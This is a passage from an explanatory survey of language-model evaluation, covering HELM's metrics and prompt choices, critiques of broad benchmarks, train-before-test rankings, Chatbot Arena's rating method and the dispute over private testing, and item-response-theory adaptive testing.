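For example, a model's ten answers might fall into two groups of five. In the first group, the average probability is 0.6 and three answers are right, so accuracy is also 0.6 and the gap is 0. In the second, the average probability is 0.9 but accuracy is still 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. Each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

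A second model that also got six of the ten right, and gave every answer a probability of 0.6, would have an ECE of 0. But its probabilities would not help a person choose which answers to check. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers to which a model gives the highest probabilities.

HELM's robustness score includes a limited worst-case test. HELM automatically makes several versions of an item, with changes such as misspellings or different capitalisation that don't change the right answer, and counts only the model's worst result. A model that gets three versions right and a fourth wrong scores zero on that item. Unlike a writer on Dynabench, the program doesn't adapt its changes to the model's replies. Liang and colleagues thought human adversarial testing was very relevant but too difficult at HELM's scale.

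For two scenarios, HELM also uses small edits that reverse the right answer, much like those in Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech project. GLM, one of the most accurate models at judging film reviews, lost more than eight percentage points on the edited reviews. Some of the existing datasets in HELM also contain adversarial material. The questions in TruthfulQA, which play on common misconceptions, targeted OpenAI's davinci, one of the models HELM later tested.

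### What accuracy alone would have hidden

The 2022 study tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios. It raised the average model's coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models caused the remaining gaps. All 30 models are now obsolete, but the results are still relevant to whether the extra metrics are worth having.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models found that more accurate models also tended to be more robust and fair, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best on all three measures. The case for measuring them separately rests on the exceptions, some of which were large. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, with 72.6%, but its robustness score was only 38.9%. That score uses the worst result across several versions of each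 question, so it doesn't mean that one typo would cut accuracy nearly in half. Still, the model's answers were clearly fragile, which couldn't be seen from its accuracy alone.

Meta's OPT showed a similar contrast when classifying online comments as toxic or not. It was about equally accurate on comments that mentioned Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%), but under the robustness test the scores fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. Some fall is to be expected, because guessing would give about 50% on this task and a model that guesses will often change its answer when the wording changes. Guessing alone doesn't explain why the score fell so much more for comments that mentioned Black people.

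Liang and colleagues also measured how well models predict the next words of tweets in different dialects. They used bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. OPT had the best overall result, but it needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40% more. Every model did worse on African American English. The dialect labels are inferred from where users live, and some text is harder for any model to predict, so the figures don't isolate the effect of dialect. Still, an average over all the tweets would have hidden the gap.

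The three most accurate models on BBQ, a test whose questions invite stereotyped answers, were also the only ones whose errors in ambiguous cases leaned towards common social prejudices. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The question is who is strong, and the right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. Text-davinci-002 got 89.5% of BBQ right, and the next two models got 48.4% and 44.9%.

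Accuracy on BBQ is therefore a doubtful measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that its rankings of recent models are closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. That makes sense, since a model can choose "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly. Yet the researchers report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

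Sometimes the accuracy metric itself was flawed. HELM scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries from two news datasets. Bommasani, Liang and Lee report in *Language Models are Changing AI* that people rated these references below the summaries that language models wrote. A model could therefore lose points by writing a better summary than the reference.

### The same prompt for every model

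Standard conditions are meant to ensure that differences in scores come from the models, not the testers. HELM's results show how much the testers' choices can matter. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when Liang and colleagues put each possible answer in a separate prompt with no solved examples. When they listed all the answers in one multiple-choice prompt after five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing.

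If each developer chose its own prompt, a gap of this size could easily hide a real difference between two models. But the best format also varied from model to model, so any single prompt favours some of them. T0++, for example, was designed to follow instructions without examples, but HELM gave it five. Liang and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation and suggest that developers declare how testers should evaluate their models. That would suit each model better, but developers would regain some of the freedom to choose prompts that HELM had removed.

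A score from a standard prompt reflects both how well a model does the task and how well it handles that prompt. This may be what a customer wants to know, since few people tune their wording to each model, but it is less useful for finding out what a model can do at its best. Desai and colleagues ranked models without giving them solved examples and compared the rankings with HELM's. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten tests but only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write a short answer in an exact form. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these figures are rough, but scores on the four tests seem to have depended heavily on whether a model had seen the expected format.

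### Later versions of HELM

About a year after the original HELM, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a lighter benchmark that covered only capabilities. They added medicine, law and translation but kept just one accuracy metric for each scenario. They dropped calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer models, and dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results had closely tracked accuracy in 2022.

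Dropping calibration was largely unavoidable, but the other decision is debatable. A strong correlation across 30 models justifies dropping a metric when ranking models, but it is a weaker reason when studying a particular model. TNLG v2's performance on NarrativeQA collapsed despite the correlation. The decision also assumed that new models would behave like old ones.

HELM Lite combined its scores into a mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats, so a model's result depends on which others are included. GPT-4 came first, although other models beat it on several scenarios. The newer GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower because it was worse at following the required answer format. Liang and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that format matters when another program has to read the answer, though it would hardly matter to a person.

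They left safety to a separate benchmark, and the later leaderboards HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety also kept capabilities and safety separate. Other projects extended HELM to medical tasks (MedHELM), images and audio, according to the software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The documentation also lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity, so users could still run a multi-metric evaluation when the software went into maintenance mode in June 2026.

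The original HELM acknowledged its lack of coverage of languages other than English as one of its gaps. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, helped to fill it with seven Arabic benchmarks and averages their scores. One of them, AraTrust, tests safety with its own set of questions. The leaderboard therefore covers both ability and safety, but it doesn't measure safety on the tasks that test ability, which is close to the practice that Liang and colleagues objected to in 2022.

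HELM Arabic also shows that standard conditions can have drawbacks. To treat all models alike, Mai and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and left out models that couldn't run without it. A mistake in a shared procedure also affects every model. In the first version of HELM Arabic, a software bug left out the passages that some questions referred to. The correction, announced in June 2026, changed some scores slightly.

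### Can any set of tests be broad enough?

A year before HELM, Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no collection of datasets can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an arbitrary assortment, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that a benchmark claiming to measure general ability is a similarly arbitrary collection, and that adding more datasets won't fix this.

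Part of their argument is about how people choose the tasks. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. No theory of language understanding connects the nine tasks they kept. Their argument is also about which countries the data comes from. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. More data from the same sources would not correct that imbalance.

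Raji and colleagues also object to averaging across tasks, because the same score can be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another. For example, 80% accuracy may be fine for identifying iris species, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They would use benchmarks only for specific, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, including adversarial testing and error analysis.

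The best defense of HELM is that it isn't presented as complete. Each scenario is a specific task, much as Raji and colleagues recommend, and Liang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to what is missing. Bommasani and colleagues list other languages, copywriting and the way people and models work together as gaps. From such a list, readers can see that the results don't measure everything, and later researchers can see where to start.

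But a list of omissions doesn't make up for them. HELM appeared in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues knew they had left out dialogue and had planned separate work on it, but readers could learn little from their scores about the use that was about to become the most popular. The researchers had observed that nobody can list all the uses of a technology before it exists. Acknowledging the omissions therefore counters the charge that HELM claims too much, but it doesn't answer the objection that a finite set of tests can't measure general ability.

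A broad benchmark also inherits the faults of the datasets in it. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences for such faults. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search left 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522, from which 29 experts selected the final 445.

Just over a fifth of the papers never defined what they were trying to measure. Of the rest, 47.8% used a contested definition, as is common with concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew all their items from data that was easy to get. These percentages are approximate, because experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without submitting them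 to a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, divide it into parts and test each part separately. They also recommend checks on unrelated skills that could affect the score, such as producing a particular format. This advice supports HELM's practice of reporting many results, but following it takes more than broad coverage, because sixteen scenarios add little if several measure the same thing or if none measures what it is labeled as measuring.

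Desai and colleagues tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what each is supposed to measure, using HELM's categories where they could. They removed eight benchmarks that had technical problems or too little spread between models, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings from knowledge tests matched rankings from reasoning tests about as closely as rankings from different reasoning tests matched one another. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. For bias, the design of the test mattered more than its subject. One benchmark's results for gender were more like its own results for race than like another benchmark's results for gender.

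Someone who only wants to rank models by ability could therefore probably use far fewer capability tests than HELM or BIG-bench contains. Knowledge and reasoning could still be separate abilities, since a better-trained model may simply improve at both, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in their comparison. Several measurements are hardest to do without in safety evaluation, because a model that refused everything would get the top score on a test of refusals alone. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous.

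## The case for a single ranking

A company choosing a model to answer its customers' emails has to pick one, even if it has a table of 98 results to consider. Developers deciding which version of a model to release face a similar choice, as do researchers comparing training methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers now justify new methods largely by beating the best earlier result on a benchmark. All these decisions depend on which option ranks highest, not on the exact scores.

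Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, thinks benchmarks have been most successful at ranking models. Hardt's book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), opens with the usual criticisms, such as that competition rewards models that exploit quirks in the data. In an essay of the same title introducing the book, Hardt accepts these criticisms but points out that the field advanced anyway. Quanta Magazine, which interviewed Hardt in October 2026, reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was putting test data online for everyone to reuse, when statisticians had recommended locking it away.

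### Why the order can outlast the scores

Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested existing models on newly collected images. On one of the new test sets, the 13 leading models scored between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points lower than before. The top model fell from 96.2% to 95.6%, a score that would have tied for fifth on the old test. Yet none of the 13 moved more than one place in the ranking.

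A harder check used ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but was built to be as different as possible in other ways. Its makers filled it with noisy material from the web and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. According to Hardt's essay, the designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the models themselves were new, this result is more useful to a researcher choosing a design than to a customer choosing among finished products.

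Language models are a harder case because their developers train them on different data, much of it secret. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because it has had more practice at the kind of task in the test. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice science questions has an advantage on new ones, which differs from contamination, where the model has already seen the test questions. Hardt compares such practice to a weaker student cramming for an exam and beating a stronger one.

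### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal practice is the problem, one remedy is to train every model on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, including ANLI. They first tested each model as released. Then they trained a separate copy on each benchmark's training examples, chose the best version using held-out examples, and tested that. This required 1,464 trained models.

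They used Kendall's τ (tau) to compare two benchmarks. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and unrelated rankings would average 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means the two benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

| Rankings compared | Average τ, models as released | Average τ, after equal training |
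|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions Open (factual questions) with each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks with a test of predicting new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

After training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and it was often nearly as high between subjects as within them. A single number for each model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before training.

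The training itself might have made the rankings agree, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of the same order before it took place. They measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (an average τ of 0.78). For models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. The order therefore seems to reflect something base models had before the extra training, though this may be mostly size and computing power. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is easy to rank the largest above the smallest. Buyers usually choose between close competitors, which a test is more likely to rank in the wrong order.

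The choice of benchmarks may also have helped the rankings agree. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks use multiple-choice questions scored by accuracy, so the study can't show whether ranking models by fairness or toxicity would produce the same order.

Suitable practice material is also hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a set of competition-style problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one solved example, which the model practises on first. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, earning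 a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. This made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much more alike. When they used half the questions for practice and the other half for testing, the models did almost equally well on both halves, which suggests that practising on the test questions gives little unfair advantage.

Wang and Heckel also found that an apparent improvement can disappear when models are given equal practice. Several research groups had tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model to reason better and reported scores about 27 points higher on average than the original. After every version, including the original, was given the same practice, the gap almost vanished. One version, trained on the output of a much stronger model, was an exception and kept its lead.

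Equal preparation measures what a model could do after training on a task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. This is the right thing to measure for a company that plans to train the model on its own data. A company that will use the model as sold has reason to prefer one that is already prepared, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing is better for that purpose. Outsiders also can't easily retrain some commercial models, so the method is hardest to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

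Liang and colleagues would answer that users should look up the result closest to their own needs. Zhang and colleagues reply that benchmarks for the same skill contradict one another, so users can't tell which one to look up, and that no benchmark exactly matches a real application. This is a good argument against choosing a model by a single benchmark when the models haven't been equally prepared for it. But if a user's needs are unusual, agreement among 24 standard benchmarks doesn't guarantee that the models will rank in the same order for those needs.

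### Ranking by votes

Chatbot Arena, the most influential ranking of chatbots, relies on users' votes instead of stored answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. A user types any prompt and receives answers from two models without being told which models they are, then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site computes ratings from all of these "battles."

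Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* ÷ (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

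Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them on a scale like the one for chess players, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. In terms of ratings *R*, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*) ÷ 400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1300 and model B a rating of 1200. The exponent is −100 ÷ 400 = −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%, of their battles. If B is also 100 points above model C, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The method can therefore rank hundreds of models without matching every pair. But a 10-point lead may span several places on the leaderboard, and the higher-rated model should still win only about 51% of the time.

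Like adversarial data collection, Arena relies on people writing new prompts, but its users don't need to look for failures. They can ask for a recipe or help with a program, and they vote for the better answer even if both are excellent or both are wrong. The site picks the two models and hides their names, so a user can't easily aim a prompt at one model's weaknesses. This makes the comparison fairer than one based on questions written against a single model, and the prompts probably resemble everyday use more closely. But one user's vote settles each battle, whereas two checkers had to confirm most errors in ANLI, so a confident mistake can win in Arena if the user doesn't notice it.

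A rating also doesn't show how often a model fails. If every model on the site became twice as reliable, the ratings might hardly change.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined whether Arena applied its method evenly. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that Cohere's experience with the site prompted the study.

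Its best-known finding is that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly entering the same small Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores weren't meaningfully different. That is true, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score still gains four places without improving its model.

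The size of the advantage is much less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these can't both be right for the same simulation. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

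A rough calculation supports Arena on the question of luck alone. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical copies would be rated about 14 points too high. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of 10 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes.

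But companies normally test versions that differ. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If part of that gap is real, new votes won't remove it. Arena considers this a benefit, since the test has helped a developer find the version that people prefer. Users benefit if their tastes match those of Arena's voters, but comparisons between companies then favour whoever enters the most versions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response didn't address this point, and that hiding the discarded scores also hides how well a company's models usually do.

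Arena denied any favouritism. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also counted nine early tests for Cohere. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several versions. This suggests that the old rules were unclear on this point, so some companies may not have tested several versions because they didn't know they could.

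Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received much more data than others. Each battle gives the developers of both models a real user's prompt, and Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data. On its busiest day, a model from either company appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, giving 40.9% instead. Much of that disagreement is about what counts as open. The paper credits fully open-source models with 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights (parameters) with another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

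This data is useful because some prompts recur from month to month. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To estimate how much training on such data could help, Singh and colleagues tuned a small model on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. With no Arena data, the model beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% of the time, while its score on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that another language model judged these contests, not people, so we can't assume that the win rate would also double on the live leaderboard. Still, the two results together suggest that the Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt but not at exam questions.

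Finally, Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry model can compare models that were never matched against each other only if conditions stay roughly the same, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts, and that rating may be too low if the model was good at Russian. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

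### Arena's rules and owners in late 2026

Arena changed some of its rules soon after the dispute. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, said it would mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, and would keep the mark until 2,000 new votes had come in after release (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. Private testing continued, and developers could still withdraw a version. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

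Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. According to the policy, Arena has published its ranking software and releases a fraction of the data it collects. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers must now confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Singh and colleagues had noticed that nothing guaranteed the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use, and this rule fixes that. A company can still test many versions and release the most popular one.

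Arena no longer bases all its rankings on votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that, since 12 October 2026, Arena has used a language model to determine which commands count as failures in one of its measures for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer).

The university project has also become a valuable company. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Arena announced on 8 October that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. IT之家 also quotes Arena's statement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Arena sells its detailed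 analyses to AI developers, among others, so it earns money from companies it ranks. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that the rankings are biased, but it makes the published votes and software more important, because outsiders need them to check.

### Composite scores and separate rankings

Models can be ranked by votes or, as in GLUE, by a formula that combines the results of several benchmarks. A prominent current example of such a formula is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from an independent testing company. The index had reached version 5 by 28 October 2026, when Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much better how to raise a score than how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models.

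The makers of an index have to keep solving the harder of those two problems, because saturated components stop affecting the order. They must also decide how much weight to give each component. Suppose one model scores 80 in programming and 60 in science, and another scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, the first leads 70 to 67.5. If science counts for 70% of the total, the second leads 68.5 to 66. A new version of an index can therefore reorder models that have not changed, so scores are comparable only within the same version.

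*HUMAINE* (2025) still uses votes but tests whether one ranking suits everybody. Arena's voters are self-selected and probably know more about technology than most people. *HUMAINE* recruited more than 20,000 paid participants in the United States and Britain, aiming for about 1,000 in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant talked with two anonymous models for at least three turns about a topic from their own work or life. They then chose a winner or a tie on four qualities (task performance, conversational flow, communication style, and trust and safety) and picked an overall winner.

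The study collected 21,352 complete sets of judgments on 27 models. It extended the Bradley-Terry model so that each model has a basic skill plus a small adjustment for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and so that ties have their own probability. If η is the first model's advantage and ν measures how readily people declare a tie, then

P(first wins) = e^η ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)

and the chance of a tie is ν divided by the same sum. With an advantage of 0.2 and a ν of 0.5, the first model wins 48% of the time, the second wins 32% and the rest are ties. If ν is 4, the advantage is just as large, but 66% of the comparisons end in a tie and many more people are needed to detect it. The overall rankings also weight each group by its share of the population in census data.

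Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall favourite, with a 97% probability of being the best of the 27 models. Age groups disagreed the most, ethnic groups disagreed moderately and supporters of different political parties disagreed little. These differences did not change the top of the ranking much, which gives some support for a single ranking, at least for general conversation in two rich English-speaking countries.

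Trust and safety produced the most ties and the least certain order, with xAI's Grok 3 slightly ahead. *HUMAINE* suggests that the leading models may have become about equally safe, or that the question may not have applied to many of the conversations. Someone who has just asked for help planning a holiday has little basis for judging whether a model would behave safely in a dangerous situation.

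## The case for matching questions to each model's ability

It is hard to separate two models by a vote on a conversation in which both do equally well, or by a test item that both are almost certain to get right. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that fixed benchmarks and searches for failure both waste effort on items whose results are so predictable that they reveal little about a model's ability. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items, so a strong model spends much of the test on items it almost always passes, and a weak model on items it almost always fails. Searches for failure favour items that the model fails nearly every time.

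Wang and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Claude Opus scored 91.3% and Qwen Plus 90.4%. On the harder SuperGPQA, the same two models were more than 20 points apart. SuperGPQA also covers many more subjects, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference, but GPQA had little room left to show a gap. They would instead test each model mainly on items it passes about half the time.

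### One scale for models and questions

If each model gets different questions, their raw scores can't be compared. Two models of very different ability would both get about half of their own questions right. The comparison has to take the difficulty of the questions into account, which is the purpose of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers on one scale. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, in which

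P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses, with a question in place of the second model. Both are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0. On an easy item with a difficulty of −2, A passes 95% of the time and B 88%. On an item with a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between their abilities, A passes 62% of the time and B 38%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 7 percentage points on the first item and 24 on the second.

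An item's Fisher information measures how much it helps to estimate a test taker's ability. If p is the chance of passing the item, a small rise in ability increases p by p(1 − p) times that rise. The variance of a single answer is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the rate at which p rises with ability, divided by this variance, so it equals p(1 − p) and is largest when p is 50%.

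An item with a 50% pass rate provides 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% pass rate provides 0.0475. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 items at 50% give a standard error of 0.2. Matching that takes about 526 items at 95%, or the same number at 5%.

Nobody knows a new model's ability before testing it, so the test has to find suitable items as it goes. Educational testers have done this for decades with computerised adaptive testing. The computer picks the item that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability, then updates the estimate after each answer. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this method to safety benchmarks.

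### Choosing from existing questions

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive testing to follow models during training, when developers test often and cost matters most. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If *a* is the discrimination, the item's information becomes *a*²p(1 − p), so doubling *a* makes a well-matched item four times as informative.

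To estimate these numbers, they used existing results from 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training, using two measures for which lower is better. The first was the error in predicting a model's accuracy rank on one benchmark from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The second was how much a model's score fluctuated from one point in training to the next.

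| Test | Average ranking error, in places | Variation during training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random questions, scored by accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| 50 random questions, scored by estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| 50 matched questions, scored by estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 500 random questions, scored by accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 matched questions, scored by estimated ability | 8.3 | 4.9 |
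| Full benchmark, scored by accuracy | 9.1 | 23.8 |

With 50 questions, most of the improvement in ranking comes from accounting for difficulty and discrimination when scoring, and most of the reduction in variation comes from choosing questions to match each model's ability. The improvement in ranking is large on short tests and becomes small as tests get longer.

The variation figures are less reliable. Full benchmarks seem to vary more than random samples of 500 questions, and a shortage of questions can't explain that. The measure divides the total movement by the net change over training, so a benchmark on which a model barely improved can produce a huge number and dominate the average.

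Fluid Benchmarking also tends to avoid faulty questions, because a question with the wrong stored answer is usually bad at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. The test can stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

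### Predicting difficulty from the text

Hofmann and colleagues could use results that other people had already collected. A new question has no results, so researchers normally have to test many models on it before adding it to an adaptive test. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, reduce this work by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording. They call the approach amortised because the initial work of training the predictor is spread over all later questions.

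They used 22 datasets from HELM's collections, with answers from 172 models to more than 217,000 questions. An existing language model turned each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a simple linear formula used those numbers to predict the question's difficulty. Rasch models using these predictions fitted the results about as well as Rasch models using difficulties estimated in the usual way.

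Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates, and the predictor selects the one closest to the requested difficulty. Because the predictor selects the questions, its predictions aren't an independent check of their difficulty. A better check is to compare real models' abilities as estimated from the new and original questions. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.81, but across only eight models, none of which had been used to set the difficulties.

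Adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer, to reach 95% reliability, the level at which error accounts for 5% of the spread in estimated abilities. These savings come from 200 simulated test takers, so they describe what happens when models behave as the theory assumes. On AIR-Bench, adaptive testing reached 95% reliability with 31 questions when it could choose from a bank of 5,236, but not when the bank was much smaller.

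Their evidence against simple averages is mixed. In one experiment, they used a model's results on 50 questions to predict which of 50 others it would get right. The Rasch model scored 0.78 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The average scored 0.5, but this was inevitable because it assigns every question the same chance of being answered correctly. A second experiment is more convincing. When they picked easy or hard sets of 100 questions, the averages moved far from the full-dataset result, while the Rasch estimates stayed close to it.

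### Making new questions when the old ones run out

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (DBE), which Wang and colleagues propose, needs far fewer models to set up and can extend its own scales. It has a separate scale for each of four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following instructions with constraints such as a word limit, and keeping to a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one.

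For each category, Wang and colleagues made 500 items by combining plain requests with up to three features that tend to make them harder. They tested the items on nine reference models from four families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Because models often answer the same prompt differently each time, they planned 40 attempts per model on each item, or 180,000 answers per category. They cut about 15% of these by stopping early on items where each model had passed all or failed all of its first 14 attempts. They kept an item if at least one reference model passed it in 20% to 80% of its attempts, which left 183 to 416 items per category.

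A new model first attempts five items of varied difficulty and then items matched to its estimated ability, up to about 50 in all, with 40 attempts at each. If the estimate stays more than half a logit outside the range of the reference models, DBE searches for new items. The search tries different combinations of requests and features and rewards those with pass rates near 50%. An item the model passes half the time earns the full reward of 1, and one it passes 10% or 90% of the time earns 0.2. The reference models then attempt the new items to place the items' difficulties on the existing scale. This takes another 18,000 answers for 50 new items.

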